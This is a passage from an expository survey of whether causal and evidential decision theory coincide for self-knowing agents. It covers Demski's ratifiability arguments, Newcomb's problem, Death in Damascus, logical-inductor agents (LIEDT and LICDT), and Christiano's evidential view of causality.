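Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write out a similar pair for a network with no strategy node. The theories again differ only in the weights, so it is enough to show that learning the act does not change the weights for an agent that knows d. By Bayes' rule,

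P(x | A=a, D=d) = P(x | D=d) × P(A=a | D=d, X=x) / P(A=a | D=d).

Since D is the only direct cause of A, it screens off A from everything upstream, and the probability of the act depends only on the strategy. The numerator of the fraction, P(A=a | D=d, X=x), and the denominator are therefore both equal to the probability that d gives to a. Exploration keeps this probability above zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the two sums have the same weights. Hence edt(a) = cdt(a) for every act.

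A strategy is stable for EDT if, for an agent that knows it has that strategy, every act with more than the minimum probability has the highest conditional expectation. Stability for CDT is defined the same way, but with causal expectations. The conditional and causal expectations are equal under every strategy, so the same strategies are stable for both theories.

### Two examples

In Newcomb's problem, let the minimum probability be 0.01, and suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to select either of two strategies. The first is to take only the opaque box with probability 0.99, and the second is to take both boxes with probability 0.99. The predictor has studied the agent's character and is 99% reliable about which strategy the agent will select, but it cannot predict the random device's outcome. It fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to select the first strategy.

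Before the agent knows its strategy, taking one box is evidence that it has the one-boxing strategy, and therefore that the box is full. The probability of a full box is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802 given one-boxing and 0.0198 given two-boxing. CDT uses a probability of 0.5 for both acts.

| What the agent knows | edt(one-box) | edt(two-box) | cdt(one-box) | cdt(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
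| Neither strategy ruled out | $980,200 | $20,800 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Its strategy favours one box | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Its strategy favours both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Once the agent knows its strategy, the theories agree that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whichever strategy the agent has. The one-boxing strategy is unstable because it gives a probability of 0.99 to the worse act, while the two-boxing strategy is stable. An agent that knew it had the one-boxing strategy would expect to be far richer than one that knew it had the two-boxing strategy, but it could not keep that strategy under either theory.

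Death in Damascus shows why the theorem needs strategies and not just acts. As before, Tereza gains 10 by surviving and loses 1 by fleeing. Let f be the probability that her strategy makes her flee. Suppose that Death knows f but cannot foresee the outcome of her random device, and goes to Aleppo with the same probability f. Tereza also knows f, so under both theories staying is worth 10f to her and fleeing is worth 10(1 − f) − 1. If f is 0.01, fleeing is better (8.9 against 0.1), and if f is 0.99, staying is better (9.9 against −0.9). The values are equal only at f = 0.45, so this is the only stable strategy under either theory.

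Some problems have several stable strategies. Skyrms's nice demon, for example, pays 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 if it predicted the act correctly. If the agent takes Act 2 with probability p, and the demon predicts Act 2 with the same probability, independently of the random device, then Act 1 is worth 1 − p and Act 2 is worth 2p. The strategy is stable when p is at its minimum, at its maximum, or at 1/3. Both theories accept exactly these three strategies, but the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent will adopt. An EDT agent might settle on Act 2 and a CDT agent on Act 1 without either violating Demski's assumptions, so the theories are guaranteed to agree only on the set of acceptable strategies.

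### When the agent knows its strategy only roughly

At Tereza's stable strategy, both acts are equally good, yet she has to flee with a probability of exactly 0.45. A decision procedure might instead break ties by always staying, and an agent using it could not correctly believe that it would flee with probability 0.45. Demski himself raises the possibility that such cases count against ratifiability and do not support the claim that the two theories agree. He concedes that his conclusion depends on ratifiability, but he offers a second version of the argument for agents with a fixed procedure and imperfect self-knowledge.

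The procedure must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the agent's beliefs makes only a small change in its strategy. It must also follow EDT (or CDT) whenever the relevant expectations exist and differ by more than epsilon. As for self-knowledge, let d* be the strategy that the agent will in fact select. The agent gives probability zero to any strategy d for which

|ln d(a) − ln d*(a)| > epsilon

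for some act a. With epsilon at 0.01, it knows the probability of each act to within about 1% of its value. Continuity takes over the job of the exploration assumption, which Demski drops here.

The act can now provide only a little evidence about its causes. Under any two strategies that the agent still considers possible, the probabilities of an act differ by a factor of at most e^(2 × epsilon), so learning the act changes the odds between those strategies by at most that factor. As epsilon approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the gap between the two expectations approaches zero.

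How small epsilon has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent knows that its probability of taking one box is either 0.0099 or 0.0101, and considers the two equally likely. A predictor that can distinguish these probabilities fills the opaque box only in the second case. One-boxing then raises the probability of the million by about 0.00505, which is worth about $5,050. That exceeds the $1,000 in the transparent box, so EDT still recommends taking one box. If the two probabilities were 0.00999 and 0.01001, the increase would be worth only about $505, and EDT would recommend taking both.

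Demski then uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a stable strategy exists. The theorem is that a continuous function from a region such as a line segment, a triangle or a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The possible mixed strategies form such a region. Each strategy corresponds to beliefs the agent could have about itself, and the agent's procedure chooses a strategy based on those beliefs. If both steps are continuous, some strategy leads back to itself.

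For example, suppose that Tereza flees for certain if fleeing is ahead by more than 0.1 and stays for certain if staying is ahead by more than 0.1. Between those points, her probability of fleeing rises linearly from 0 to 1. Fleeing is ahead by 9 − 20f, so a probability f of fleeing leads her to choose that same probability when f = 0.5 + 5 × (9 − 20f). The solution is about 0.4505, close to the 0.45 of the exact theorem.

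Brouwer's theorem applies separately to the EDT procedure and the CDT procedure, and it doesn't determine where their fixed points lie. In the nice demon's problem, one procedure's fixed point might be near Act 1 and the other's near Act 2. Demski acknowledges that the two equilibria need not be close, but replies that one could construct procedures for both theories that come within epsilon of any equilibrium in the exact theorem. This shows that the two theories can agree closely, though procedures designed independently may not.

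For exact self-knowledge, he later relied on Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, which uses a related fixed-point argument to study idealized oracles that accurately answer questions about themselves. Without such a result, the assumption of ratifiability might be impossible to satisfy, in which case the theorem would be true but apply to no agents.

### Rating acts or rating strategies

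Demski's agent chooses a strategy, but the proof compares the expectations of acts. It seems more natural for the agent to compare the expectations of strategies, but Demski admits that this would invalidate his conclusion.

In the Newcomb example, the agent expects $990,010 conditional on the strategy that favours one box and $10,990 conditional on the other, so EDT would choose the first. But an intervention on D cuts the arrows from the agent's character, which the predictor examined, so the probability of a full box stays at 0.5. The causal expectations are then $500,010 and $500,990, and CDT would choose the second. The two theories now disagree about D instead of A, because D still has unobserved causes.

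MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, also give an agent's decision rule its own node. In one example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with identical source code, which is a common cause of their decision rules. Conditioning on its own rule gives an agent evidence about its twin's rule, which favours cooperation. If the agent instead intervenes on its own rule, the twin's stays the same, so defection is better. But in their model of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the decision rule itself, so both methods favour one-boxing. Whether the two theories disagree when they rate strategies therefore depends on where the predictor gets its information.

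Demski replies that ratifiability rules out the comparison. If the agent already knows its strategy, every other strategy has probability zero, so expectations conditional on those strategies are undefined. He therefore considers it natural to rate acts, which keep a nonzero probability even when the agent knows D. The reply is consistent, but it depends mostly on ratifiability, and an EDT agent that doesn't yet know its strategy has no obvious reason to ignore the evidence its choice of strategy would provide. In a note to a later version of the post, Demski describes this reasoning as "much too fast".

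### Randomness that nothing else can foresee

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski calls implementability "the hardest one to swallow" of his remaining assumptions. Implementability requires that nothing is correlated with the agent's randomization, except through the strategy or as an effect of the act. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they toss coins to decide which patients get a drug. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring causal expectations in Newcomb's problem would require assigning acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

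Suppose instead that the agent's random device is a program that starts from a number called a seed, and that the predictor has seen the seed. The predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent is going to take one box. For an agent that knows it will two-box with probability 0.99, edt(one-box) is now $1,000,000 and edt(two-box) is $1,000. The seed is a second direct cause of the act, and an intervention on the act also cuts the arrow from the seed. Under CDT, the probability of a full box therefore stays at 0.01, which gives one-boxing a value of $10,000 and two-boxing a value of $11,000. So EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, even though the agent knows its strategy exactly.

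A predictor might also foresee how an agent's mind resolves a tie. *Dicing with death* considers a version of Death in Damascus in which Death cannot predict a coin toss but can predict whatever ends the agent's indecision. The outcome looks like chance to the agent, but Death can predict it, so an agent that relies on its own indecision to randomize violates implementability.

Demski's first defence is that the causal arrows in such examples are wrong. If the agent faced the seed-reading predictor many times, it would find that the box was full whenever it happened to take one box and empty whenever it took two. An agent that learns causes from its own experiments would conclude that its act fills the box. With an arrow from the act to the box, cdt(one-box) becomes $1,000,000 as well, and the theories agree on one-boxing.

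Demski supports this with a game in which the agent calls heads or tails and an opponent who sees the call ensures that the agent gets nothing. A CDT agent might believe that the other call would have paid 1. It would then come to expect 1/2 from each call, although it always gets 0, and would turn down a sure 1/4 to keep playing. Demski holds that an agent's beliefs about what its acts would lead to should not contain errors that experience could systematically correct. He concedes that none of these arguments is conclusive. They also do not cover acts that the agent stops taking.

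The defence also changes what counts as a cause. Someone who thinks of causes as physical will reject the new arrow because the predictor filled the box before the act, however regular the correlation. Copies of an agent are a harder case, because if two distant copies of a deterministic program make the same choice, their choices cannot cause each other without making the causal network circular. Demski answers that the agent should think of itself as controlling its exact copy through logic, since both choices are the output of one computation. That doesn't settle what to do about agents whose choices are correlated but not identical. MacDermott and colleagues add that no one yet knows how an agent would discover logical causes from observation and experiment.

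Demski's other defence does not use the random device. He points out that only some agents select probabilities and then randomize, and that implementability requires them to place "an absurd degree of trust" in the result. In this third version of the argument, D stands for the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to take each act, and the agent takes the act with the highest expectation. The agent can still be uncertain about what it will do. For example, Alice is playing rock-paper-scissors against a friend who can predict her fairly well. She leans towards rock, realizes that her friend will expect it and play paper, switches to scissors, and keeps switching in this way until she runs out of time. Her beliefs move away from certainty because any act she felt sure of would look like a mistake.

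If her estimate is accurate to within epsilon, it should screen off her act from its earlier causes as epsilon shrinks. This can fail because the act now depends on the exact state of her beliefs, and a tiny difference in them may decide between rock and scissors. If her friend's prediction depends on the same difference, the act remains evidence about the prediction however small epsilon becomes. Demski therefore has to assume that the relation between D and its causes is continuous. Instead of trusting a random device, the proof assumes that nothing else in the world correlates with the fine detail of the agent's beliefs.

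### What both theories then recommend

Where the assumptions hold, both theories give the same advice, and it is mostly what causal theorists have always recommended. Both recommend taking two boxes against a predictor that knows the agent's strategy but not the outcome of its randomization, and both recommend defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two prisoners from the earlier example share a strategy that they both know but randomize separately. If the strategy is to confess with probability 0.99, a prisoner expects 4.95 years in prison if he confesses and 7.93 if he stays silent. If the strategy is to confess with probability 0.01, he expects 0.05 years if he confesses and 1.07 if he stays silent. Confessing is better in both cases, so only a strategy that gives silence the minimum probability is stable.

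Demski describes this as two-boxing against an imperfect predictor. More precisely, the predictor must know no more than the agent does. As with the tickle defence, EDT recommends one box again if the predictor knows even slightly more, which here means foreseeing the random device well enough to be right more than 50.05% of the time, whichever act the device selects.

He concludes more broadly that an agent with enough introspection has basically one way to reason about what its acts would lead to. He is aware of the objection that decision theory should also cover agents whose introspection fails, but he doubts that advanced AI systems will face any fundamental barrier to introspection.

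He doesn't think the shared advice is good, since he would like agents to cooperate with their copies and to get the million in Newcomb's problem. In 2017 he thought agents should solve these problems by means such as bargaining or choosing a policy before they know which situation they are in, rather than by reasoning about the consequences of single acts. He soon became "much less optimistic" about the general argument because of a discussion of XOR Blackmail, a problem his network cannot represent.

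## Agents built on a logical inductor

Demski's theorem assumes that an agent knows its own mixed strategy and randomizes in a way that nothing else can predict. He also examined two agent designs that nearly meet both assumptions without a random device. Each combines a logical inductor, which supplies probabilities, with a rule that uses them to choose actions. The designs, LIEDT and LICDT, are attempts to implement EDT and CDT respectively. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had discussed both since shortly after logical induction was invented, mostly as simple baselines for better designs to beat.

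LIEDT and LICDT make the same choice in two versions of Newcomb's problem. They take both boxes if the predictor knows no more than the agent does, and one box if the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do. LIEDT therefore departs from the usual evidential answer in the first version, and LICDT from the usual causal answer in the second.

### How the agents choose

Each agent faces a problem repeatedly. On round n it consults an inductor that has run for n steps. P_n denotes the inductor's probabilities at that point, E_n the expectations that follow from them, A_n the agent's act and U_n its payoff. The agent is a deterministic program, so "the agent takes one box on round n" is a mathematical sentence, and the inductor can assign it a probability as it would any other.

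Before choosing, the agent checks whether it should explore. Demski uses a sentence S_n that refers to its own probability:

S_n is true exactly when P_n(S_n) < epsilon.

The agent explores if and only if S_n is true. As with the earlier sentence with a threshold of 0.8, the price of S_n ends up almost exactly at its threshold. Suppose epsilon is 0.02. If the price stayed clearly below two cents, S_n would always be true and a trader could profit by buying shares. If it stayed clearly above, S_n would always be false and a trader could profit by selling them. To an efficient trader, exploration therefore looks like an event with a 2% chance, even though the agent's code determines when it happens.

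When exploring, the agent uses a similar trick to choose its act. It takes the act with the lowest probability, according to the inductor, conditional on exploring. If there are two acts and the inductor gives one a higher probability, the agent takes the other, so the inductor ends up giving each a conditional probability of about 1/2. Each act therefore has an overall probability of at least about epsilon/2, or 1%.

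Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, explains this use of self-prediction in the talk *What Would I Do?* A program that needs a coin toss can predict what it will do and then do the opposite. He cautions that the results need not look like coin tosses. If the program chooses between left and right, the proportion of lefts must come arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often, but it need not stay there. The program might go left many times in a row, although no efficient predictor could have known this in advance.

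On rounds when it does not explore, the agent takes the act with the highest expectation. The two designs differ only in how they calculate it:

LIEDT: E_n(U_n | A_n=a)

LICDT: E_n(U_n | A_n=a and S_n)

LIEDT evaluates an act by the payoff it expects given that it takes the act for any reason, while LICDT considers only cases where it takes the act as exploration. LICDT uses the same idea as a randomized clinical trial. A deliberately chosen act might share a cause with the payoff, but an act chosen as if by a coin toss should not.

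Both agents need exploration to learn about the acts they don't prefer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that doesn't explore and chooses between receiving $5 and $10. Suppose one trader holds most of the wealth in the inductor's market and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent relies on the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because it was right about the $5 and its other bet is void when the agent doesn't take the $10. It can repeat these bets every round, so the agent may never take the $10. If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the $10, and the trader loses money each time until its bets no longer move the prices.

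Exploration is risky, since even one bad act might be disastrous. Shrinking epsilon over time would reduce the risk, but Garrabrant says in *What Would I Do?* that this fails if epsilon goes to zero at any quickly computable rate. Traders could pick out a very sparse series of rounds and, at little cost, arrange the prices so that the agent never explores on them. To prevent this, the agent has to explore infinitely often within every series of rounds that a fast program can pick out. With more complicated rules, it can do so while exploring on a vanishing proportion of all rounds.

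### A predictor that knows only what the agent knows

Demski's version of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor the agent's own inductor. Let p_n be the probability that this inductor gives to one-boxing on round n. Instead of making a yes-or-no forecast, the predictor puts 10 × p_n in the opaque box. The transparent box holds 1, which Demski counts as a cost of one-boxing:

U_n = 10 × p_n − 1 if the agent takes one box

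U_n = 10 × p_n if the agent takes both

Demski proves that, from some round on, LIEDT takes both boxes whenever it is not exploring. Yet it seems that an EDT agent should take one box and collect nearly 9. The agent would do best by taking both boxes when the predictor had predicted one-boxing, but it cannot do this regularly, because the inductor would learn to predict it.

His proof takes only a few lines, but it helps to spell out the steps. The conditional expectations are

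E_n(U_n | one-box) = 10 × E_n(p_n | one-box) − 1

E_n(U_n | two-box) = 10 × E_n(p_n | two-box)

One-boxing can have a higher expected utility than two-boxing only if it is evidence for a higher p_n. But p_n is one of the inductor's own probabilities, and a logical inductor's estimates of these become almost exact. Let δ be the probability it assigns to p_n lying outside a small interval around the true value. As n grows, both δ and the width of the interval shrink towards zero.

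Learning the act could undermine this knowledge only if the act were extremely improbable. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that p_n lies outside the interval given an act is at most δ divided by the probability of the act. Exploration keeps the probability of each act at about epsilon/2 or more, so this conditional probability is at most about 2δ/epsilon. For example, if epsilon is 0.02 and δ is 0.00001, the bound is 0.001. Because epsilon is fixed, the bound goes to zero as δ does.

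Both conditional expectations of p_n therefore approach p_n, so the expected payoff of two-boxing exceeds that of one-boxing by almost exactly 1, whatever p_n is. Once the error is small enough, LIEDT takes both boxes on every round in which it does not explore. In the terms of the tickle defence, the act is no longer evidence about the money. LIEDT reaches this point by knowing its own probabilities, rather than by examining its beliefs and desires as Huttegger's agent does.

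If epsilon is 0.02, p_n falls to about 0.01 and the agent averages about 0.09 per round, whereas an agent that took one box except when exploring would average about 8.91. LIEDT comes to two-box even if it has already seen the better payoffs. Suppose that it starts as a one-boxer with p_n at 0.99. It then gets 8.9 on most rounds and 9.9 on the rare rounds when it explores by taking both boxes. It learns that two-boxing pays more and does it more often, so p_n falls. Both payoffs fall with p_n, but two-boxing still pays 1 more than one-boxing at every stage.

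Garrabrant had described the same failure in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, using a version of his earlier example. The agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if its own inductor predicts that it will take the $5. It learns to take the $10 and misses the larger reward. He makes a similar argument about the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent plays against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict the rounds on which the agent defects to explore. Defecting earns a high reward on those rounds, so the agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

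Demski takes the theorem to show that the usual argument for one-boxing under EDT has a hidden premise about how the agent handles logical uncertainty. The act and the forecast are supposed to be correlated because both depend on what the agent's program will output, which the agent is uncertain about. But a logical inductor handles that uncertainty in a way that leaves no correlation between the act and the forecast when the predictor has the same information.

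His proof covers only LIEDT, but it works for LICDT with one small change. LICDT conditions on both S_n and the act, which together also have a probability of about epsilon/2, so the bound still goes to zero and LICDT takes both boxes too.

### Predictors that know more

Exploration is unpredictable only to programs that lack the computing power to run the agent's inductor. A stronger predictor can calculate P_n(S_n) and so predict whether the agent will explore. If the predictor is always right about the act, the opaque box contains 10 when the agent takes one box and 0 when it takes both. The payoff is then 9 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and Demski says both agents take one box.

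The table compares three predictors, assuming that epsilon is 0.02 and that the agent has so far taken both boxes except when exploring. The second predictor makes a yes-or-no forecast that is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent takes and whether or not it is exploring.

| What the predictor knows | Expectation of one-boxing | Expectation of two-boxing | Both agents learn to take |
|---|---|---|---|
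| Only the agent's own probabilities | −0.9 | 0.1 | Both boxes |
| Each act with 99% reliability | 8.9 | 0.1 | One box |
| Each act with certainty | 9 | 0 | One box |

The agents' choice depends on how often the predictor is right on the rounds when they explore, not on its overall success rate. With these payoffs, it has to be right on more than 55% of those rounds for the agents to take one box. Against agents that take one box only when exploring, a predictor that forecast two-boxing on every round would also be right about 99% of the time. But it would be wrong on every one of those exploratory rounds, so the agents would never see one-boxing rewarded.

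Garrabrant makes the same point in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. If the predictor is strong enough to foresee exploration, the agent gains by exploring into the $5 and loses by exploring into the $10. It should then learn to take the $5. (The post has "10" at this point, apparently by mistake.)

Demski proved that LIEDT takes both boxes against a predictor with the same inductor. He asserted without proof that both agents take one box against a predictor that knows the act, though this follows from a simple theorem he proved about payoffs that depend only on the act. He also asserted without proof that both agents take two boxes whenever the predictor is fallible. The 99% predictor in the table shows that this claim is too broad, unless "fallible" means that the predictor knows no more about the act than the agent does. In the same discussion, Demski allows that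 both agents could take one box against a predictor more powerful than they are.

### The law of logical causality

Demski had already proposed a rule, the law of logical causality, that would produce this pattern. If learning that some event occurred would change the probability that an agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the act, downstream of it in the causal network. Roughly, anything that knows more about the agent's act than the agent does counts as downstream. This includes a predictor that knows the act exactly, and Death in the Death in Damascus problem if Death can foresee every move.

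The law closes the gap between the two expectations almost by definition. The gap arises only when the act is evidence about some upstream condition C. But if the act changes the probability of C, then learning C would also change the probability of the act, so the law moves C downstream. Only conditions that the act gives no evidence about can stay upstream, and they produce no gap. An agent that knows its own strategy can leave most of the ordinary causes of its behaviour upstream, because learning about them would no longer change its estimate of what it will do.

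LICDT follows the law because it learns what an act leads to from the rounds in which it explored by taking that act. If the predictor foresees exploration, LICDT is in the same position as the agent that repeatedly faces the seed-reading predictor. The opaque box is full whenever LICDT explores by taking one box, so LICDT concludes that taking one box fills the opaque box. LICDT also pays in XOR Blackmail, where CDT is supposed to refuse, because it learns in the same way there.

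A causal theorist who thinks of causes as physical will say that LICDT one-boxes because it is mistaken about causes. On that view, LICDT's agreement with LIEDT gives little evidence about CDT.

Exploration also produces only part of what the law requires. Demski suggests that if something made people smoke by causing their hands to slip after they had decided, it would count as downstream of smoking under the law. Suppose a harmful condition is present on 30% of rounds. When it is present and the agent is not exploring, the agent's hand slips and takes a cigarette 10% of the time. The agent otherwise smokes only as exploration, on 1% of all rounds. The probability of the condition is then 82% given that the agent smokes, but still 30% given that it smokes as exploration, since the condition does not influence exploration. LIEDT would treat smoking as strong evidence of the condition, as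 the law requires, but LICDT would not. They can disagree because the expected payoff from smoking depends on whether the agent was exploring.

Demski therefore adds a condition. He expects CDT and EDT to coincide if the agent knows its own strategy, if its counterfactuals satisfy the law of logical causality, and if the environment responds in the same way to exploratory and deliberate acts. Logical induction provides the self-knowledge, and learning from exploration is supposed to make the counterfactuals satisfy the law. The agent's design cannot guarantee that the environment responds in the same way to both kinds of act. In a problem called Troll Bridge, for example, the payoff depends on the mechanism that makes the agent explore.

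### Fair problems and an unproved conjecture

To state the condition on the environment precisely, Demski defines a decision problem as a rule that gives a payoff for each agent and each round. He calls the problem fair if it meets two requirements whenever the probabilities of an agent's acts settle down to limits:

- The expected payoff of each act also has a limit, and any other agent whose acts have the same limiting probabilities gets the same limiting payoffs.
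- These limits are the same when the agent takes the act as exploration as when it takes the act for any reason.

His justification is that the environment should respond to what an agent does and not to its reasons for doing it. Otherwise someone could design a problem that punished only the users of one decision theory. He doesn't expect the definition to be especially good and invites alternatives.

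LIEDT rates an act by its expected payoff when taken for any reason, and LICDT rates it by its expected payoff when taken as exploration. The second requirement in the definition of a fair problem makes these two ratings equal in the limit. For these agents, the equality of expectations is therefore an assumption about the problem rather than a finding about the theories, and it leaves open whether the agents also make the same choices.

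Demski shows that the two agents agree in the simplest problems, where the payoff depends only on the act, in the same way for every agent and every round, and no two acts have the same payoff. Exploration keeps giving the inductor information about each act, so it eventually learns the payoffs accurately enough to rank the acts correctly. From then on, both agents take the best act whenever they are not exploring. Demski calls this theorem "fairly boring", but it covers Newcomb's problem with a predictor that always knows the act, because each act then has a fixed payoff of 9 or 0.

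Other problems are harder because the payoffs depend on what the agent expects itself to do. Demski observes that such a problem has at least one equilibrium, the counterpart of a stable strategy in his earlier theorem, if the limiting payoffs vary continuously with the limiting probabilities of the acts. In a fair problem, both agents have the same equilibria. If either agent's probabilities converge, they converge to an equilibrium.

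Tereza's problem shows how an agent can reach an equilibrium that requires it to randomize. Suppose Tereza is a LIEDT agent and Death uses her inductor. Let f be the inductor's probability that she will flee. To remove any further chance, suppose she receives the expected value of her act directly. As before, the two acts are equally good at f = 0.45.

In *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant describes a general way to prove where such an agent ends up, which is to assume that the probability does not settle at the predicted value and show how a trader could profit. If f were above 0.46 infinitely often, staying would look better on those rounds, and Tereza would flee only as exploration. A trader could then sell shares in "Tereza flees" for at least 46 cents each and pay out on only about one in a hundred. Its profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor does not allow. The same reasoning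 shows that f cannot be below 0.44 infinitely often, and it works for any other fixed distance from 0.45.

Tereza doesn't need a random device or a tie-breaking rule, because her two expectations are so close that tiny errors in the prices decide which is higher. No efficient predictor can foresee those errors. LICDT ends up at 0.45 for the same reason.

In problems with several equilibria, a LIEDT agent and a LICDT agent could settle on different acts, but so could two LIEDT agents. For example, in a version of Skyrms's nice demon that uses the agent's own inductor, an agent that is nearly sure it will take one of the acts does better by taking it, so it keeps taking it. Which act an agent settles on may depend on the initial prices in its inductor.

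For this reason, Demski's conjecture compares the limits that each design can reach rather than what two particular agents do. He first restricts the class of problems to those that are deterministically fair, meaning that the payoff on each round depends only on the act and on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor gives to its acts. His version of Newcomb's problem meets this definition, as do the versions of Tereza's problem and the nice demon above. The 99% predictor problem does not, because the payoff also depends on whether the predictor happens to make an error.

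The conjecture is that LIEDT and LICDT can reach the same mixed strategies in any deterministically fair problem with continuous payoffs. If LIEDT settles on a strategy with one logical inductor, LICDT settles on that strategy with some logical inductor, and vice versa. Demski could not prove this, although he thought a proof might not be very hard. The two agents have few ways to differ in these problems, because the environment can't respond to whether the agent is exploring. The obstacle is that researchers know little about when these agents settle on a strategy, or how well they then do.

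The conjecture does not apply to agents whose behavior never converges. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives a reason to expect such cases when agents play games against each other. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In some games with exactly one Nash equilibrium, players who always choose the best response to their predictions of each other never approach it.

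A proof of the conjecture would apply only to agents that learn from exploration, in problems that treat exploratory and deliberate acts alike. It also would not show that someone who thinks of causes as physical should accept LICDT as a form of CDT.

### Agents that test promises

Demski has since worked on other theories of agents that reason about themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. It studies versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first updating on its observations. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) bears more directly on Newcomb's problem. It describes agents that learn to choose without assigning probabilities to their own acts.

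On each round, such an agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers many hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. This means that the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

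Oesterheld and colleagues build an agent of this kind that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth, but small regular allowances let it bid again later.

These agents learn to take one box if the predictor is always right. Consider the hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises $1,000,000. One-boxing always pays that amount, so the agent can give an estimate below $1,000,000 only finitely many times. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its rewards must average at least $1,000,000 in the long run. Two-boxing pays only $1,000, so the agent must take one box on all but a vanishing proportion of rounds.

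LIEDT and LICDT do the same against this predictor. The proof requires one-boxing to have a guaranteed reward, so it does not contradict LIEDT's two-boxing against a weaker predictor. If the agent could see the amount in the opaque box before choosing, the same theorem would support two-boxing, since that would guarantee the visible amount plus $1,000. LIEDT is in nearly that position when the predictor uses LIEDT's inductor, because LIEDT knows p_n and p_n determines the contents of the box.

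The agents behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about its reward on the current round. Their criterion doesn't require an agent to choose its test rounds at random. If two prisoners always test confession on the same rounds, each finds that confessing leads to four years in prison, so both have reason to stay silent. An equally powerful partner can't predict LIEDT's tests, so it usually stays silent while LIEDT tests confession. LIEDT therefore finds that it does better by confessing, and learns to confess. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, and also allows pairs of their agents that learn to confess almost every time.

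The theory does not settle Demski's conjecture. It defines rewards only for the options an agent takes, so it contains no causal expectation to compare with the conditional one. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally agree with EDT in problems like Newcomb's. They consider it unsatisfactory to require rational agents to randomize, but LICDT relies on randomizing to learn what its acts cause.

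## The view that causal expectations reduce to conditional ones

The arguments so far rely on the agent's self-knowledge. As that improves, the agent's act gives it less evidence about earlier events, and its conditional expectations move closer to its causal ones. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, and the philosopher Huw Price also argue that the two theories agree, but they think the causal expectations have to change to match the conditional ones, because a causal supposition should guide choice only where the two match. On this view, both theories usually recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

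### What the agent will expect once it has chosen

Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT*, gives the argument in its simplest form. An agent has to pick L or R. If it picks L, it will expect the outcomes with the probabilities it now assigns conditional on picking L, and likewise for R. To choose an act is therefore to choose one of these two distributions, and the agent should choose the better one. It will never find itself expecting the distribution that it gets by supposing an intervention, so Christiano sees no reason for that distribution to enter the decision. (Demski later used bets to formalize this argument.)

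For instance, the agent in the first Newcomb example calculates cdt(one-box) using a 10.8% chance that the opaque box is full. But as soon as it has taken one box, it will think the opaque box is 99% likely to be full.

A causalist accepts all of this but denies that the agent chooses between the two distributions. The conditional expectation of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing. One-boxing raises the expectation by $980,000 because it is evidence of what the predictor did last night, but the act itself loses the agent $1,000. *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco 2025) gives a more ordinary example. Seeing a therapist is evidence that a person suffers from anxiety, but nobody should avoid therapists for that reason.

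The tickle defence deals with the therapist example, since people can usually tell whether they are anxious, but Newcomb's problem has no such easy answer. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) traces the disagreement to two intuitions, each of which a person can find compelling in the right mood. EDT recommends the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes, while CDT recommends the act that gives the best distribution holding fixed whatever the agent can't affect. Christiano's argument assumes the first standard, so it explains the appeal of EDT better than it refutes CDT. In a sequel, *EDT vs CDT 2*, he concedes one important argument for CDT, which is that EDT can require an agent to condition on something impossible.

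### Causality for an evidential reasoner

In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Christiano answers the objection that EDT seems to have no place for the difference between correlation and causation, which matters a great deal in practice. A causal diagram implies many facts about which variables are independent of each other, given the values of others. Christiano proposes that, for making decisions, causality consists only of these statistical facts.

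Suppose an agent is making a decision X in order to influence Y, and its beliefs satisfy every independence implied by some diagram containing both. Let Z be all the inputs to the decision, including the agent's observations and the policy it follows. Given Z, nothing further upstream is correlated with X, so

E(Y | X=x, Z=z) = E(Y | do(X=x), Z=z).

An EDT agent that conditions on its inputs will therefore make the same choice as a CDT agent that uses the diagram. The EDT agent can also delete everything upstream of X. This greatly simplifies the model, because that part includes the agent's entire thought process, which it could never model in full. Christiano sees ordinary causal reasoning as a shortcut to the right conditional expectations.

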